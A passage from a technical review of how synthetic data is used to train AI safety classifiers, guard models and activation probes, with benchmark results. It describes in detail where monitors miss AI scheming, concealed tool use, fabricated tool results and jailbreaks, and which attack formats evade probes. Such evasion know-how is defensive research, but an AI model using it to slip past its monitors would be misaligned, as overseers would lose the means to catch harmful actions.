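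The method controls a prompt's position in embedding space only roughly. Adding token embeddings discards word order, so "you deserve to be hurt, not helped" and "you deserve to be helped, not hurt" have the same target vector. The category name, not the vector, indicates which meaning the generator should write. When Rad and colleagues generate new data, they also take the targets from prompts already in the dataset. This keeps the original distribution and varies the wording, but provides no targets in regions where the dataset has no prompts.

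The next stage rewrites prompts and rejects near-copies, and is meant to cover a wider range of prompts. A second model checks that each rewrite keeps its label and follows at least one of the requested changes. If a rewrite fails either check, the model returns a description of the problem and triggers another attempt. The checks therefore affect label quality as well as variety.

Rad and colleagues report significant improvements in guard models trained on the augmented data. They compared classifiers trained on the original prompts alone, on those plus the output of the embedding-based stage, and on all of these plus the rewritten prompts. The training set grew at each step, so a gain could come from quantity as easily as from better coverage. Training on the original prompts plus an equal number of ordinary paraphrases would have been a useful control. They also merged the datasets' harms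 into four broad categories, so a category's score could hide a failure on a rare kind of harm.

### Sampling dimensions and debating labels

*BARRED* needs only a task description and a few unlabelled examples. Its language model first lists dimensions and their possible values. The pipeline then picks a dimension, one of its values and a label at random, and prompts for an example close to the policy's boundary.

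This random selection makes values from dimensions with fewer options more common. With ten dimensions, a value from a dimension with five options has a 2% chance of being selected, while one from a dimension with fifty options has a 0.2% chance. The pipeline also specifies only one dimension per example, so it can cover every value and still rarely produce an unusual combination, such as an indirect request in the middle of a long technical conversation.

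Next, a model called the Advocate defends the proposed label in every round, and a panel of judge models decides whether to accept it. The judges can change their positions between rounds. The pipeline adds an example to the training set only if all the judges agree with the label, and it revises or discards the rest.

The developers tested the method on four narrow policies: responding to repeated messages, protecting employees' locations, following instructions for a research plan, and complying with rules on health advice. The table shows accuracy on human-curated test examples.

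| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Research plans | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on BARRED data | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen 14B, prompted | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 14B, trained on BARRED data | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Best model without BARRED training | 94% | 87% | 92% | 85% |

Training produced large gains, and synthetic data alone was enough for small models to match the best larger ones. The claim that they consistently outperform those models is less certain, because GPT-4.1-nano's lead over the best alternative is between zero and four points, and two points on the repetition test is about three of the test's 158 dialogues. The large gains also include learning what the policy means and how to answer. A model that scores around 50% with only a prompt may not have understood the task, so its improvement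 is little evidence of better coverage of unusual cases.

*BARRED* reports that both the dimensions and the debate were critical in ablations. Removing the dimensions should mainly change the diversity of the examples, if their number, labels and checks stay the same. The number is easy to hold fixed because the pipeline generates examples until it reaches a chosen total.

Removing the debate changes the labels and also stops disputed examples from being revised or discarded. Whenever the pipeline discards an example, it draws a new dimension and value for the replacement. Values that often lead to disputes will therefore be rarer in the final data than in the random draws, even though the debate was meant only to improve accuracy. A developer could detect this by counting how often each value appears before and after the debate.

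### Generators trained against the classifier

Adversarial training generates text that targets the classifier's current errors. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* uses reinforcement learning, which trains a generator to produce more of the kind of text that earns a high reward. If the reward is for fooling the classifier, the generator may exploit one weakness repeatedly, and its output can decay into near-copies of a single successful text.

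More rounds of such training could add thousands of examples with almost no new coverage. The classifier might learn to block that one pattern and improve only on the generator's latest output. Its score against the generator would still rise, so detecting the problem would require a comparison with a classifier trained on the same number of varied examples. The reward can also favour wrong labels. When the pipeline labels a harmless text as harmful, an accurate classifier will always disagree, and the disagreement counts as fooling the classifier.

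The output of prompted generators can become less varied in a similar way, even without reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues stored successful attacks and showed some of them to the model as examples when it wrote new ones. This makes the new attacks more likely to succeed, but it also encourages the model to imitate whatever worked first.

Filters for repetition catch only some of this. HaloGuard's pipeline discards a translation of eight or more words if the number of distinct words is less than 40% of the total, or if any two-word sequence occurs at least four times. The developers added this rule after one translation model fell into loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. The rule checks each text separately, so a thousand fluent copies of the same attack would all pass. The project does compare submissions with one another in its contests between human attackers, where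 it removes similar ones and rewards novelty. A generator's reward could include the same comparison and a check that each text's label is still correct.

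## Tests on kinds of harm absent from the training data

A developer can generate examples only of harms that somebody has thought of. To detect other kinds of harm, a guard model has to generalise from the harms it was trained on, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not guarantee that it will. Most of the experiments described so far provide little evidence about this ability, because their test sets covered the same groups, policies or categories as the generated data.

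### Why existing guard models are hard to test

Researchers can test a guard model on an unseen kind of harm only if they know that its training data contains no examples of that harm. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, point out that developers train their guards on vast safety datasets, so finding several kinds of failure that are new to every guard would be a research project in itself. A benchmark made of such failures would also become outdated quickly, because developers would train their next models on them.

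The MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark avoids the problem by supplying a restricted training set on which researchers train their own guards. The set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to a chatbot. A language model wrote the answers under instructions to show a given level of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each answer was, and the label depends on that score rather than on the instructions.

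Feng and colleagues kept seven kinds of failure out of the training set and built a test set for each. To check the separation, they gave a language model a description of each kind and had it look for matches in a sample of the training conversations. It found matches in less than 3% of the sample for six kinds and in 7.8% for the seventh, controlling behaviour. The researchers attribute most matches to errors by the model. But if a tenth of the matches for controlling behaviour were genuine, the full training set would contain more than 600 examples of it.

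Although the guard's own training data left out these kinds of failure, the pretraining data of the language models that Feng and colleagues started from probably included text about flattery, blackmail and insecure code. They argue that a guard learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from later training, and the low recall on several kinds of failure supports this.

### Recall on the unseen kinds

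The main results come from a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, a pretrained Google model. Feng and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless conversations of the familiar type, and it caught 90.8% of familiar harms.

| Unseen kind | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
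| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request hidden in a code or a story | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans in its visible reasoning to cause harm undetected | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool use | Takes unrequested actions, such as emailing out user data, and conceals them | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed or non-existent tool call worked | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security flaw | 0.0% |

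Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, which includes kinds of harm that were in the training data. The average for the seven unseen kinds alone is 31.3%.

The guard did better when the test data differed less from its training data. For controlling behaviour, sycophancy and scheming, the prompts came from the same source as in training, and only the answers were of a new kind. The tool and code conversations differ from the training data throughout, and the harm in them has little to do with offensive or dangerous wording. In the printed example of insecure code, the assistant completes a car-maintenance app and puts a user's input straight into a database command. Learning to recognise harmful advice would not help a guard detect this flaw.

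Larger guards did only slightly better. The version based on Gemma 2 27B averaged 32.9% on the unseen kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues trained guards from six models in two families, and all six had a recall of 0.0% on insecure code.

### Whether more kinds in training help with new ones

Commercial guards learn from many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains, and enough variety might teach a guard to recognise harm in general. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the test sets into the training data. When only one kind is added, the results are ambiguous because some kinds resemble each other. For example, adding the hidden tool use conversations raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, but both sets consist of conversations with tool calls.

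They therefore compared two ways of using the same additional kinds of harm. To measure recall on scheming, for instance, they trained six guards, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds. They counted a scheming conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it, and called the result the union. They also trained a single guard, called all-but-one, on the original data plus all six other kinds.

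Both arrangements benefit if scheming resembles one of the other kinds. If examples of jailbreaks are enough for a guard to flag some scheming conversation, the guard trained on jailbreaks will flag it and the union will include it. Only the all-but-one guard can learn from the kinds in combination, so when it catches conversations that all six separate guards miss, similarity to a single other kind is unlikely to be the explanation.

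| Unseen kind | No added kinds | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

Variety in the training data made a clear difference for scheming and hidden tool use. At least 23% of the scheming conversations were missed by all six separate guards but caught by the all-but-one guard. For the other five kinds of harm, the all-but-one guard was at most about two points ahead of the six separate guards taken together, and for jailbreaks it was seven points behind. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some kinds of failure but that developers should not rely on it alone.

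The union had a looser limit on false positives, which biases the comparison against variety. Each of its six guards could flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. The union's lead on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that variety did not help there. However, the all-but-one guard had more data. It trained on 8,000 to 9,700 added conversations, depending on the kind of harm left out, while each separate guard trained on 583 to 2,203. Some of the gain on scheming may therefore come from quantity rather than variety. Training a combined guard on a sample of about 1,500 added conversations would show how much.

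The gain on scheming appeared in all six models, but the gain on hidden tool use appeared only in the three Gemma models. In the three Qwen2.5 models, the all-but-one guard's recall on hidden tool use ranged from 1.4 points above the union's to 3.4 points below it. For two Gemma models, adding six kinds of harm lowered recall on controlling behaviour by about three points compared with adding none (from 72.0% to 68.6% in the smallest). That could be chance, but it is what one would expect if new kinds of harm compete with old ones for a small model's capacity.

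A developer deciding whether to add more kinds of harm can ignore the union and compare the first and last columns, where average recall on the unseen kind rose from 31.3% to 51.8%. The developer needs to know whether the guard learned to recognise harm, more than whether variety, similarity or quantity caused the rise. All the added conversations were harmful and most looked unlike the original data, while Feng and colleagues measured false positives on ordinary harmless conversations. A guard that had learned to flag anything unusual would therefore have scored well. Adding harmless tool calls and sound code to both the training data and the test would rule out this explanation.

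### Flagging whatever is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is designed to flag unusual inputs. It scores how far a text is from the training data, whether or not the text is harmful. Feng and colleagues added two such detectors to their guard.

The first uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each token of a text. It fine-tunes a model on the safe training conversations, then averages the model's perplexity over all the tokens of a new conversation. This works well for sycophancy, where flattering words raise perplexity throughout the answer. But averaging hides a short anomaly. If 20 tokens in a conversation of 500 have a perplexity of 100 and the rest have 5, the average is only 8.8.

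The second detector uses the guard's internal activations at the last token of the conversation. Let *a* be the activations for a new conversation, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations for safe training conversations. The score is the Mahalanobis distance,

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

which treats a deviation as large if safe conversations vary little in that direction.

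The final score is the guard's score plus λ times the detector's. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar harms at a 1% false positive rate, so the unseen kinds of harm did not influence the choice.

With both detectors, the reported average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, and from 31.3% to 39.2% on the unseen kinds alone. Recall improved most on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 70.0%, and reached 51.4% on scheming. It stayed below 3% on both tool sets and on insecure code, even though those conversations look least like the training data. Perplexity may be part of the reason, since program code and tool logs are often easy to predict. Adding perplexity to the guard cut recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%, whereas adding only the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 8.5%.

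Feng and colleagues achieved nearly as much with a simpler change. When they let the guard alone flag 2% of familiar harmless conversations instead of 1%, its average recall, again including familiar harms, was 44.1%. They also report that a small guard with detectors can match one 20 times its size. This is true of the Qwen2.5 models, where the smallest guard with both detectors averaged 36.7% and the largest without them averaged 36.0%. In the Gemma family, the smallest guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the largest without them.

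The main drawback of OOD detection is false alarms on unusual but harmless text. Feng and colleagues measured these on 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

| Method | Average recall, including familiar harms | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
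| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding twenty harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training examples of normal inputs removed most of the false alarms without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily correct such errors once they confirm that the inputs are harmless.

The formula may explain why so few examples were enough. As an invented example, suppose 40,000 safe English conversations have a variance of 0.0001 in the direction that separates them from Swahili, and Swahili lies 1 unit away. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 gives a Swahili conversation a distance of 100. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the variance to about 0.0006 and reduces the distance to about 41.

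The same calculation would also make a harmful conversation in Swahili look more normal. The guard itself would then have to catch it, and the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili to test whether it can. Every other harmless novelty, such as Amharic or a new programming language, may need its own correction. Until someone makes that correction, people who write in those languages will face false alarms.

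### Synthetic examples of unfamiliar text

Feng and colleagues' detectors learn only from familiar text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) instead had Llama 3 70B write examples of unfamiliar text, and trained classifiers to label text as acceptable, harmful or unfamiliar.

The familiar texts were online comments labelled for toxicity in one set of experiments, and chatbot answers labelled for unethical but non-violent behaviour, one of several categories in BeaverTails, in another. The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts misclassified as familiar when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The third column gives the best of four standard methods, which use only the scores or activations of a classifier trained on familiar text.

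| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Best standard method | Synthetic examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | ToxiGen statements | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical answers | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical answers | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

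Synthetic examples worked much better than the standard methods in every row. They worked perfectly for maths problems, which are easy to distinguish from online comments. For new categories of harm, however, more than half of the unfamiliar texts were still classified as familiar. Even with real examples, half of the discrimination and hate speech went undetected, so part of the difficulty is that the categories overlap.

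In the experiment with sexual content, drugs and weapons, the unfamiliar class also lowered accuracy on the original task from 83.5% to 68.9%. With real examples, accuracy fell to 73.5%.

These tests are easier than MOOD's in one important respect, because Abbas and colleagues wrote prompts for each type of unfamiliar text. For the test on maths problems, for example, the generator produced maths problems. A developer who can describe a new kind of harm that precisely could add examples of it directly to the guard's training data.

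In a further experiment, Abbas and colleagues tested a detector on a type of text that the generator had not been asked for. They trained it on synthetic ToxiGen-style statements and maths problems, then tested it on programming tasks, none of which passed as familiar. But when they trained only on the ToxiGen-style statements, the share of maths problems that passed was 41 points higher with synthetic statements than with real ones. Synthetic maths may have taught the detector to treat technical text as unfamiliar, which would be enough for it to reject code. It is much less clear that examples of one kind of harm would help it notice another.

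### Familiar harms in unfamiliar formats

Sometimes a familiar harm appears in a new format. For example, a safety classifier trained on chat may have to judge the log of an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email or a web browser. Synthetic data can help here because a model can rewrite known cases in the new format.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had an uncensored model turn them into conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. They trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small existing guard for prompts and answers, on the resulting 8,482 examples, which included the original prompts and answers.

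They trained the model with a contrastive loss as well as ordinary classification. The contrastive loss rewards the model for giving similar internal representations to versions of the same case that share a label, and different representations to everything else. Another term penalises the model for being more confident than its accuracy across versions justifies.

The guard was tested on three benchmarks. One, ATBench, contains agent logs in a layout absent from the training data. The other two require a guard to apply a policy supplied with each example. For comparison, the table includes a guard from *AgentDoG* (2026) designed for agent logs.

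| Guard | ATBench F1 | PolicyGuardBench F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| After ordinary training on the rewritten cases | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| After the full UniGuard training | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |

Of the 45 points the guard gained on average, 32 came from ordinary training on the rewritten cases and 13 from the two additional terms. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and answers, its F1 fell by 0.35 points on average, so it kept its original ability.

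UniGuard's F1 scores overstate its performance if it simply flags more examples. On a benchmark where half the examples are unsafe, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7, close to UniGuard's scores on the first two benchmarks. Pham and colleagues' other results suggest that UniGuard does better than flagging everything. When it classified only the cases it was most confident about, about 73% of ATBench, its F1 rose to 75.0. False positive rates would settle whether it is simply flagging more.

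Pham and colleagues also retrained the guard several times, leaving out one format each time. Leaving out prompts, answers or conversations lowered scores by at most 0.4 points on any benchmark. Leaving out the single-agent logs lowered scores by about four points on each of the first two benchmarks. However, those logs make up 47% of the examples, so the larger drop may partly reflect the smaller training set.

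The rewriting added new kinds of harm to the training data as well as new formats. The agent logs illustrate 14 kinds of failure, such as choosing an unsafe tool or trusting a tool's result too readily, and many of these cannot occur in a single prompt. In one printed example, an unsafe chatbot answer becomes a log in which the agent picks a malicious tool. The guard had therefore seen agent logs before it was tested. Pham and colleagues state that they do not claim robustness to new domains, tools or policies. When they added synthetic examples based on PolicyGuardBench's own training policies, F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark and by less than half a point on the other two.

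*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents Safiron, a guard that reads an agent's plan and flags risks before the agent acts. Planning models use different formats, so an adapter first converts each plan to a common one. The training data comes from AuraGen, a generator that writes a harmless plan, inserts a risk from a chosen category and filters the results with a reward model. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains over strong baselines on their own human-verified benchmark, and robust transfer between settings.

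Inserting a risk into a harmless plan produces something like the paired edits discussed earlier, but a guard may learn to detect where the generator inserted a step. According to *DRAFT* (2026), AuraGen's developers can adjust the category and difficulty of each risk, which helps them test a guard systematically on the risks they know. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that the labels apply to whole plans, so the data does not identify the step at which a plan becomes dangerous.

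*AgentDoG* covers a wider range of examples by sampling the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the resulting harm independently. This can produce combinations nobody would have thought to request, such as a rare source with an unusual consequence. Transfer to a new layout or a new planner is useful to a developer whose customers build agents in many ways, but it doesn't show that a classifier can recognize a new kind of harm, which MOOD's results suggest is much harder.

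### Probes trained on other models' text

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. Researchers often train probes by feeding the monitored model texts it did not write and recording the activations.

A standard language model produces the same activations for the same tokens in the same order, whoever wrote them. The risk in training a probe on those activations therefore comes from which texts the training set contains. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect deception using false statements written by people. The model reads these statements in a context that gives it no reason to deceive anyone. In use, the probe has to recognise deceptive answers that the model itself produces in pursuit of some goal. A probe trained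 on the false statements might learn to detect falsehood and miss a misleading answer in which every sentence is true.

*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* makes the related criticism that earlier work mostly evaluated probes on human-written answers about factual matters. It trains probes on simple data and tests them on models' own deceptive behaviour. However, the deception in those tests is generally obvious from the whole transcript, so success does not show that a probe could find deception that a text classifier would miss.

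*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* covers an easier target, conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. According to the abstract of a workshop talk on such probes, training on synthetic data gave a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied, out-of-distribution real-world data, a performance comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. This is encouraging evidence that generated text can train a detector for real text. But the stakes of a conversation are usually visible in what the user says, so it may matter little who wrote the training examples. According to the post on these probes, detectors for different concepts may generalise differently, partly because realistic training data is easier to obtain for some concepts than for others.

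An AUROC of 0.91 also doesn't determine how many harmful texts a probe catches at a low false positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* showed that a jailbreak detector's threshold can transfer poorly to real prompts when it was chosen on curated text. Researchers could isolate the effect of authorship by training one probe on text written by the monitored model and another on text written by a different model, with the two training sets matched in size, topics and labels. They could then compare the probes' recall on the monitored model's harmful answers at the same false positive rate, separately for kinds of harm present in the training data and kinds absent from it.

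## Evidence from moderation systems in use

Evidence from systems in use is less complete than evidence from benchmarks such as MOOD, which have a label for every text. Live traffic is not fully labeled because harmful texts are rare in it and most messages never reach a human reviewer. However, evidence from live traffic concerns the texts that classifiers actually have to judge.

### How OpenAI found rare harms in 2022

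In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the moderation model the company ran on its own traffic. In a sample of users' prompts, they found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, a labeller would need to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 that involve self-harm, and about 590,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

The developers had trouble finding public data on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so they began with text from GPT-3. They filled the slots in their prompt templates at random. In the self-harm template, they also banned the phrase "self-harm" from the output, which should keep a classifier from just learning the phrase. They used the labelled texts to train both the first classifier and the human annotators.

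The developers then used that classifier to help find real examples. In each round, they drew a large random sample of traffic, scored it with the latest model and chose texts for labelling, some at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5. They also grouped the chosen texts by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 texts therefore got ten times the weight of a group of 100, not a hundred times.

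To compare this method with random selection, they started both from 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 labelled production texts in each of three rounds. Only 3.4% of the randomly selected texts were undesired, compared with about 40% of those the method chose. The method raised the share of hateful threats from 0.03% to 0.67%, a factor of 22, and the share of self-harm from 0.09% to 1.85%. In 6,000 labelled texts, there would be about 110 cases of self-harm instead of five. Classifiers trained on the method's selections also improved more in every category than those trained on random selections.

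An operator with enough traffic can use its current model to find many rare cases without generating them, though harms that the model scores near zero still turn up only at their natural frequency. Synthetic data can help indirectly by improving the first model used for this search.

### Two opposite results with synthetic data

Markov and colleagues report one experiment in which synthetic data helped and one in which it hurt. In the first, 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a classifier that scores texts at random gets a value roughly equal to the share of harmful texts. In the second experiment, the developers added twice as much generated text as they had labelled examples, and performance fell.

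Some of the curated examples targeted an error in earlier versions of the model, which had classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The developers filled templates such as "X is selfish" with either a demographic group, to make a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", to make a harmless one. They believe this contrast taught the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself.

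In the second experiment, the labels came directly from the prompts, and Markov and colleagues suspect that the resulting noise interfered with the model's training. They add that earlier studies had found benefits from synthetic data when there were only a few labelled examples, whereas OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled set.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments can't separate them. The curated examples were added to about 90,000 public ones, before training included any labelled production text, while the noisy examples were added to a large set of good data. The two additions also differed in quantity, label quality and the use of contrasts. Retraining with corrected labels on the noisy examples would have isolated the effect of label errors. Adding the curated examples to the large set would have shown whether they still helped.

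The table gives average precision on production text for some categories. The third column shows the effect of a method that uses 100,000 unlabelled production texts.

| Category | Public data | Public data, adapted to unlabelled traffic | Public and synthetic data | With 60,000 labelled production texts as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
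| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped with sexual content involving minors even more than with hateful content. A contrast between people and blankets can't explain that, so something else in the 69,000 examples must have helped too. The synthetic examples barely helped with self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell. On average across all eight categories, they raised the score by 0.073, and the labelled production texts raised it by a further 0.255. The production texts had an advantage because they came from the same traffic as the test.

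The figures for the rarest categories are probably noisy. If the validation set of about 5,500 texts had the same frequencies as the random samples, it contained about five cases of self-harm and 14 of graphic violence.

The method in the third column trains a second network to distinguish public from production text using the classifier's internal features, while the classifier learns features that make the two hard to tell apart. This is meant to reduce something like the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. For self-harm and graphic violence, the method helped far more than the synthetic examples and needed no new labels. Most of the benefit disappeared once the training data included labelled production text.

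Templates can also cause the kind of error they are meant to fix. Markov and colleagues warn that, with unbalanced data, a model may treat anything of the form "X is hateful" as hateful. To find such phrases, they deleted words from training examples while the model's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, but some of the others revealed shortcuts the model had learned.

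OpenAI's moderation model flagged the phrase "all immigrants.", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. Those examples came from HateCheck, a functional test suite that OpenAI had used as training data. Ordinary collected text caused a similar problem. The model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, apparently because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets.

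### Detectors on a random day of Twitter

For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI could not share its production texts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a public test in which hate speech is about as frequent as it is on Twitter. It samples the roughly 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 at random in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

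Publicly available detectors had an average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored 95.1% on the English functional tests and 10.1% on random English tweets.

Part of this fall occurs because hate is rare in random tweets, which lowers precision even if a detector classifies every kind of post as accurately as before.

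A comparison on the Nigerian sample rules out that explanation, because the best open-source detector and Perspective scored the same tweets. The open-source detector reached 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. Tonneau and colleagues based their labelling instructions partly on the definition used to train the open-source detector, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

Covering the right targets of hate also seems to matter. Across the 12 samples, detectors did better where the groups covered by academic datasets resembled the groups attacked in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. In two thirds of the samples, political hate was much more common in the tweets than in academic datasets, and in ten of the 12 it was over-represented among the tweets that detectors missed. With only 12 samples, other differences between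 them could contribute to these results. For example, the Indian sample had a good match and the highest score, but it also had the highest frequency of hate, which by itself raises average precision.

The *HateDay* result on targets applies to both synthetic and collected training data, although the study did not compare the two. A generator working from a list of ethnic and religious groups will produce few attacks on a party's supporters, however many examples the developer requests. Labelling a random sample of real posts first would show which targets are missing from the list.

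The false alarms include real examples of hard negatives. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Many neutral tweets with high scores quoted or mentioned hate speech, and others would have been hateful with a few letters changed.

To catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. A typical batch of 1,000 contains seven hateful tweets, and moderators would read 100 tweets to find about six of them. Tonneau and colleagues chose their detectors in August 2024 and could not test platforms' private systems, which also draw on user reports and account histories, so current systems may do much better. Even a large random sample gives only a rough estimate where hate is rare, because it contains few hateful tweets (31 in the Kenyan sample).

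### The successor to Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the guards that Sharma and colleagues tested by leaving harmless topics out of the training data. The developers still generate training data from a written constitution, which now covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. Most of the reported improvements come from changes to the classifiers, not to the data.

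The older system judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. The new system judges an answer together with its prompt. The developers didn't need any special training for this, because their existing type of prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new design, so the difference could be due to chance. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the final version.

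The final version also uses a probe on the protected model's activations, which passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on about 7,000 exchanges by human attackers whose work was not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that training largely on generated text can prepare a classifier for attacks that people write, at least under a narrow policy.

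The developers trained the probe on about a quarter of their dataset and found that more examples didn't improve it. Sharma and colleagues had found that more data did help their larger classifiers. A linear probe has much less capacity, which may explain the difference. Adding examples from the same pipeline doesn't test whether new kinds of text would help.

During December 2025, the developers ran the final system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, where its verdicts did not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of traffic. They compare this with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but when they measured the older design themselves, it flagged 0.073%. The final system flagged about a third less than that, and two intermediate designs flagged less than the final system (0.036% and 0.038%).

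None of these figures is a false positive rate, because nobody labelled the traffic. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a fifth of the flags would be correct if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, but every flag would be wrong if it caught none. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest training data that better represents production traffic, and synthetic examples targeted at the intended boundary between harmful and harmless.

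### Long prompts and Gemini's probes

A change in prompt length can make a classifier fail even when the harmful request is familiar. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The probes' training data came from three sources: random user traffic, attacks and harmless security questions curated and labelled by experts, and synthetic conversations. Some of the synthetic conversations gradually become malicious. Others, the hard negatives, look similar but stay harmless. The main training set contained no very long prompts, although Gemini accepts more than a million tokens.

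To test long prompts, they placed short requests before, after or between the contents of code repositories. The table compares five probes.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
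| Learned weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A plain average of the token scores fails because a harmful request of 100 tokens is about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest score solves this, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. The fourth probe averages the scores within each ten-token window and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect.

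Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but training cost 22 times as much. For this shift, changing how the probe combines its scores worked nearly as well without new data. Training the probe to detect a harm that it misses at every prompt length would still require new examples.

Other shifts remained difficult. The probe with ten-token windows missed 26% of synthetic attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included similar conversations. It missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Its overall test error was still only 2.64%, because the measure weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss. That weighting suits a service with mostly harmless traffic, but the overall error is a poor measure of recall on rare attacks.

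Some of the tests are also small. Every false positive rate on the harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 conversations. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now in use on Gemini, but the error rates they give come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Retraining after release

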